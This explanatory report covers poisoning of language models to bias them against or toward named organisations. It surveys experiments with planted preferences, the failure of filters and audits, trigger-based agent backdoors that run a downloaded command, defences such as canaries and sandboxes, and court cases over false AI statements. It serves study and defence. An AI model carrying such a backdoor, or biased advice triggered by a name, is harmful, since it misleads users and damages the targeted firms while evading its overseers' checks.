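*Phantom Transfer* tested defences against a planted liking for Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The poison was in the fine-tuning data, and in the main experiments every example was poisoned, which no one could achieve by posting on the web. The examples looked like ordinary questions with short answers. The researchers measured the effect by asking each model to name its favourite thing of some kind, using 50 variations of the question, and counting how often it named the target. Models fine-tuned on clean data almost never named it.

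The team first tested its filters on an older type of attack, and a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset. Against the new data, no version of either filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so they did no better than chance.

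The researchers also had another model paraphrase every answer in the data. The table shows how often two OpenAI models named the target after training on each version. For the baseline, the researchers removed a random 10% of the examples.

| Target | GPT-4.1, baseline | Informed judge | Paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, baseline | Informed judge | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
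| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing seems to have helped more than the paper suggests when it calls the reductions marginal. On average, it cut how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target from 60% to 33%, and how often GPT-4.1 did from 57% to 39%, although the smaller model named the United Kingdom more often. Each figure is based on only 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could be chance. Still, a model that names the target a third of the time is clearly biased.

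The team then audited models with a planted liking for Reagan. When another model interrogated them automatically, they scored much the same as a clean model. Direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge found something suspicious in 100% of these evaluations of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of the evaluations of the clean model. At these rates, if one model in 100 were poisoned, only about 3% of the models that failed the audit would actually be poisoned.

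Direct questions did substantially worse on models that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt mentioned Reagan. These models are closer to the problem a company faces, because the bias appears only if the auditor mentions the right name.

The results may not apply to web text. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If the same were true in pretraining, an attacker would need to poison an enormous number of pages.

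### Comparing answers across matched names

A tester who has a particular company in mind can ask a model the same questions about several companies, changing only the name. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, and Lamerton and Roger used the same method on their politically loyal models.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. If the model gives a bad answer about one company with probability p and about the other with probability q, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level, is:

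n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here n is the number of answers per company. Suppose 5% of a model's answers about a similar workshop wrongly criticise its brakes.

| Share of answers that criticise Marrowby's brakes | Answers needed about each workshop |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 10 |
| 15% | about 140 |
| 8% | about 1,060 |
| 6% | about 8,200 |

A backdoor can spread to similar names, so the choice of comparison companies matters. If poison aimed at Marrowby also affected other makers of cargo bikes, comparing Marrowby only with them would not reveal the poison. A careful tester would also include an unrelated firm, such as a furniture maker.

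A difference between names gives a developer a reason to look at the data, but it doesn't prove poisoning. Customers may have written honest complaints about one firm, and Parikh's results show that ordinary training can favour some brands.

Developers can't easily run this test for every organisation. Checking a million organisations with 140 answers each would take 140 million answers, and at the 5% significance level about 50,000 organisations would look different by chance.

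### Tracing answers and planting canaries

A developer that finds a suspicious answer can search the training data for its source, but a text search misses paraphrases. Influence functions, a statistical method, estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a given document had counted for more in training. Researchers at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023 and found that a document's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the test text. An article that begins with failing brakes and then names Marrowby might therefore not show up as the source of an answer that names Marrowby first.

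The training data may no longer exist, or the tester may not have access to it. *ToxScreen* cites work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, who extracted memorised poison from the model's weights. Their method assumes that one fixed phrase precedes every triggered prompt, so it doesn't cover a trigger such as a company's name, which can appear anywhere in a prompt.

A developer can test its defences by planting harmless backdoors, called canaries, in its own training corpus. For example, a canary might teach the model to add a certain phrase whenever an invented company is mentioned. The developer then checks which filters, training stages and audits catch the canaries. If auditors find only 5 of 20, their failure to find any other backdoors is very weak evidence that there are none.

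Anthropic ran a similar exercise with a post-trained model in 2025. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. A company checking whether a model has been poisoned to target it can normally only prompt the model too.

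Outsiders, too, can plant canaries to learn whether a developer trains on their pages. Bouaziz and colleagues designed the hidden behaviour in *Winter Soldier* for this purpose, and could detect it with near certainty after poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. That is still a lot of text for a small website. A 2024 study of "copyright traps" in a 1.3-billion-parameter model found that existing methods could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. A single unusual sentence on Marrowby's site would probably not show whether a developer had trained on it.

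### Removing the poison

Retraining without the poisoned documents is the most reliable fix, provided the developer can identify them all. It is affordable if the poison came from a fine-tuning dataset, because the developer can discard that dataset and repeat only the fine-tuning. If the poison is scattered through a web corpus, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining, which costs far more.

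Adding clean data is cheaper but doesn't always help. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter agent. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it took hold often, and extra clean examples didn't prevent it. The clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger, so adding more could make a backdoor harder to notice. *Phantom Transfer* found the opposite pattern, in which the poisoned share of the data mattered, so a developer can't know in advance whether adding clean data will work.

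*ToxScreen* tried removing parts of the model, in the hope that the backdoor depended on fewer of them than general ability did. This failed for planted negativity. Removing half of the attention heads or layers reduced the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but it also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to about 44%. At 90% removal, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, while the negativity rose to between 61% and 81%.

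### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can prevent some of the harm from a poisoned agent without finding the poison. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to run a command, and other software can check or block it. Hu and colleagues, who planted the backdoor triggered by a company's name in file paths, consider this more practical than guaranteeing clean data. Deleting the trigger from the input would be impractical because the agent needs the file paths to do its work.

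The researchers suggest running agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment that contains only the files and network access a task requires. Their planted command had to download a program from the attacker's server, so a sandbox that blocked unfamiliar addresses would have stopped it even if nobody had recognised the command as malicious. But setting up a computer often involves legitimate downloads, and all the requests in the main test were for this kind of setup. An organisation could allow these downloads by keeping a list of approved sites.

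Another suggestion is a classifier that screens each command before it runs. If the planted command is always the same, a given classifier would probably catch it every time or never. If the classifier instead missed 1% of malicious commands at random, an attacker could still succeed through repeated attempts. The largest agent in the study produced the planted command in about half of its attempts, so 200 requests containing the trigger would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. Requiring human confirmation for risky operations would also help, but not much if people approve nearly everything. The study's main experiments measured the attack without these proposed defences.

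A company can also run its agent on copies of the same task in a sandbox, with its own name in the file paths of some copies and an invented name in the others. If the attempts were independent, five would give a 97% chance of seeing the planted command at least once at the largest agent's rate. At the smallest agent's rate of 0.7%, a 95% chance would require nearly 430 attempts.

None of this would stop an agent that only gives biased advice. A purchasing agent that always finds a reason to prefer Marrowby's rival needs no unusual permissions. Marrowby can't restrict the agent either, because it runs on the computers of Marrowby's customers.

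### What a targeted organisation can see and request

A company often learns about a false AI answer from lost business. The Minnesota solar firm Wolf River Electric noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, former customers explained that they had seen a claim on Google that the firm had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the firm. Wolf River would have had no sign of customers it lost before they signed a contract.

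Regular checks can find such answers earlier. The company can ask several chatbots the questions its customers would ask, with search on and off, and record the wording, date and model version each time. It should include questions that worried customers ask, such as whether the company is a scam. The records also help if the company complains to the developer, who may be unable to reproduce a single bad answer.

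Most chatbots have a button or form for reporting answers, but a complaint may take time to reach anyone who can act. In February 2026, two related Munich publishers sent Google a lawyer's letter, with a copy by email, complaining about a false AI Overview (the summary above its search results). According to the regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), Google replied the same day, saying it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referring them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks after the letter, Google asked for more information.

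The court noted that the EU's data protection law gives individuals a right to have false personal data corrected, but gives companies no such right. It found that the AI Act allowed the publishers only to complain to the supervising authority, so they had to rely on German law protecting a company's reputation.

A good complaint gives the developer the name of the targeted organisation and the false claim, which no general audit can supply. The developer can then search its training data for the claim and train the model directly against it, which worked well in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

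Developers can also act without changing the model's weights. They can instruct the model to look up questions about the company, give it the company's reply as a source, or filter the false claim out of its answers. A crude filter, such as one that blocks the company's name, can do more harm than the claim, because a chatbot that can't write "Marrowby" can't recommend the workshop's bikes. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain people's names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said Hood had gone to prison for bribery.

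These changes work only where the developer runs the model. If the developer has published the weights, other people's copies will stay poisoned until those people install a corrected version, and some never will.

### What courts have decided about false AI statements

None of the best-known lawsuits over false AI statements involves proven planting of training data, but they show whom a company might hold responsible. The Munich decision of 28 May 2026 is the clearest win for companies so far. Google's overview had linked the publishers to subscription scams and unrelated firms. The court granted an interim injunction against most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

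Google argued that the overview only summarised other people's pages. The court treated it as Google's own statement, because Google's AI had written it in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It refused to apply the limited liability that search engines have for ordinary results. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google disagrees with the ruling and said in June that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

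The court held Google responsible even though some of the disputed claims might have come from anonymous customer reviews, because Google had made the claims its own and hadn't shown that they were true. A developer might therefore be liable for repeating planted text. By the time of the ruling, Google's overview no longer contained the disputed text, and one version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The court still saw a risk that the claims would be repeated, because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty.

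The court's reasoning fits retrieval better than training. The court expected Google to compare the overview with the pages it was based on, which Google could do without contacting their authors. When a claim comes from a model's weights, the developer may have no list of pages to check it against. The developer could still block the claim after a complaint, but another court might expect less checking beforehand.

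American courts have decided less. In Wolf River's suit against Google, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had asked too late to move the case out of state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The ruling decided only where the case would be heard. The law firm Quinn Emanuel puts Wolf River's claim at more than $100 million.

Two cases brought by individuals went further. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer that falsely described Walters as having been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. In July 2026, the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's AI products generated false accusations of serious crimes. The judge applied established defamation law and left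 the new questions about AI open.

Starbuck's complaint lists public posts to Google executives in 2023 and 2024, two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025, and 22 false statements that followed the letters. In American law, a public figure suing for defamation has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts can treat a well-known company as a public figure, so a record of when the company complained could become important evidence if a chatbot keeps repeating a false claim about it.
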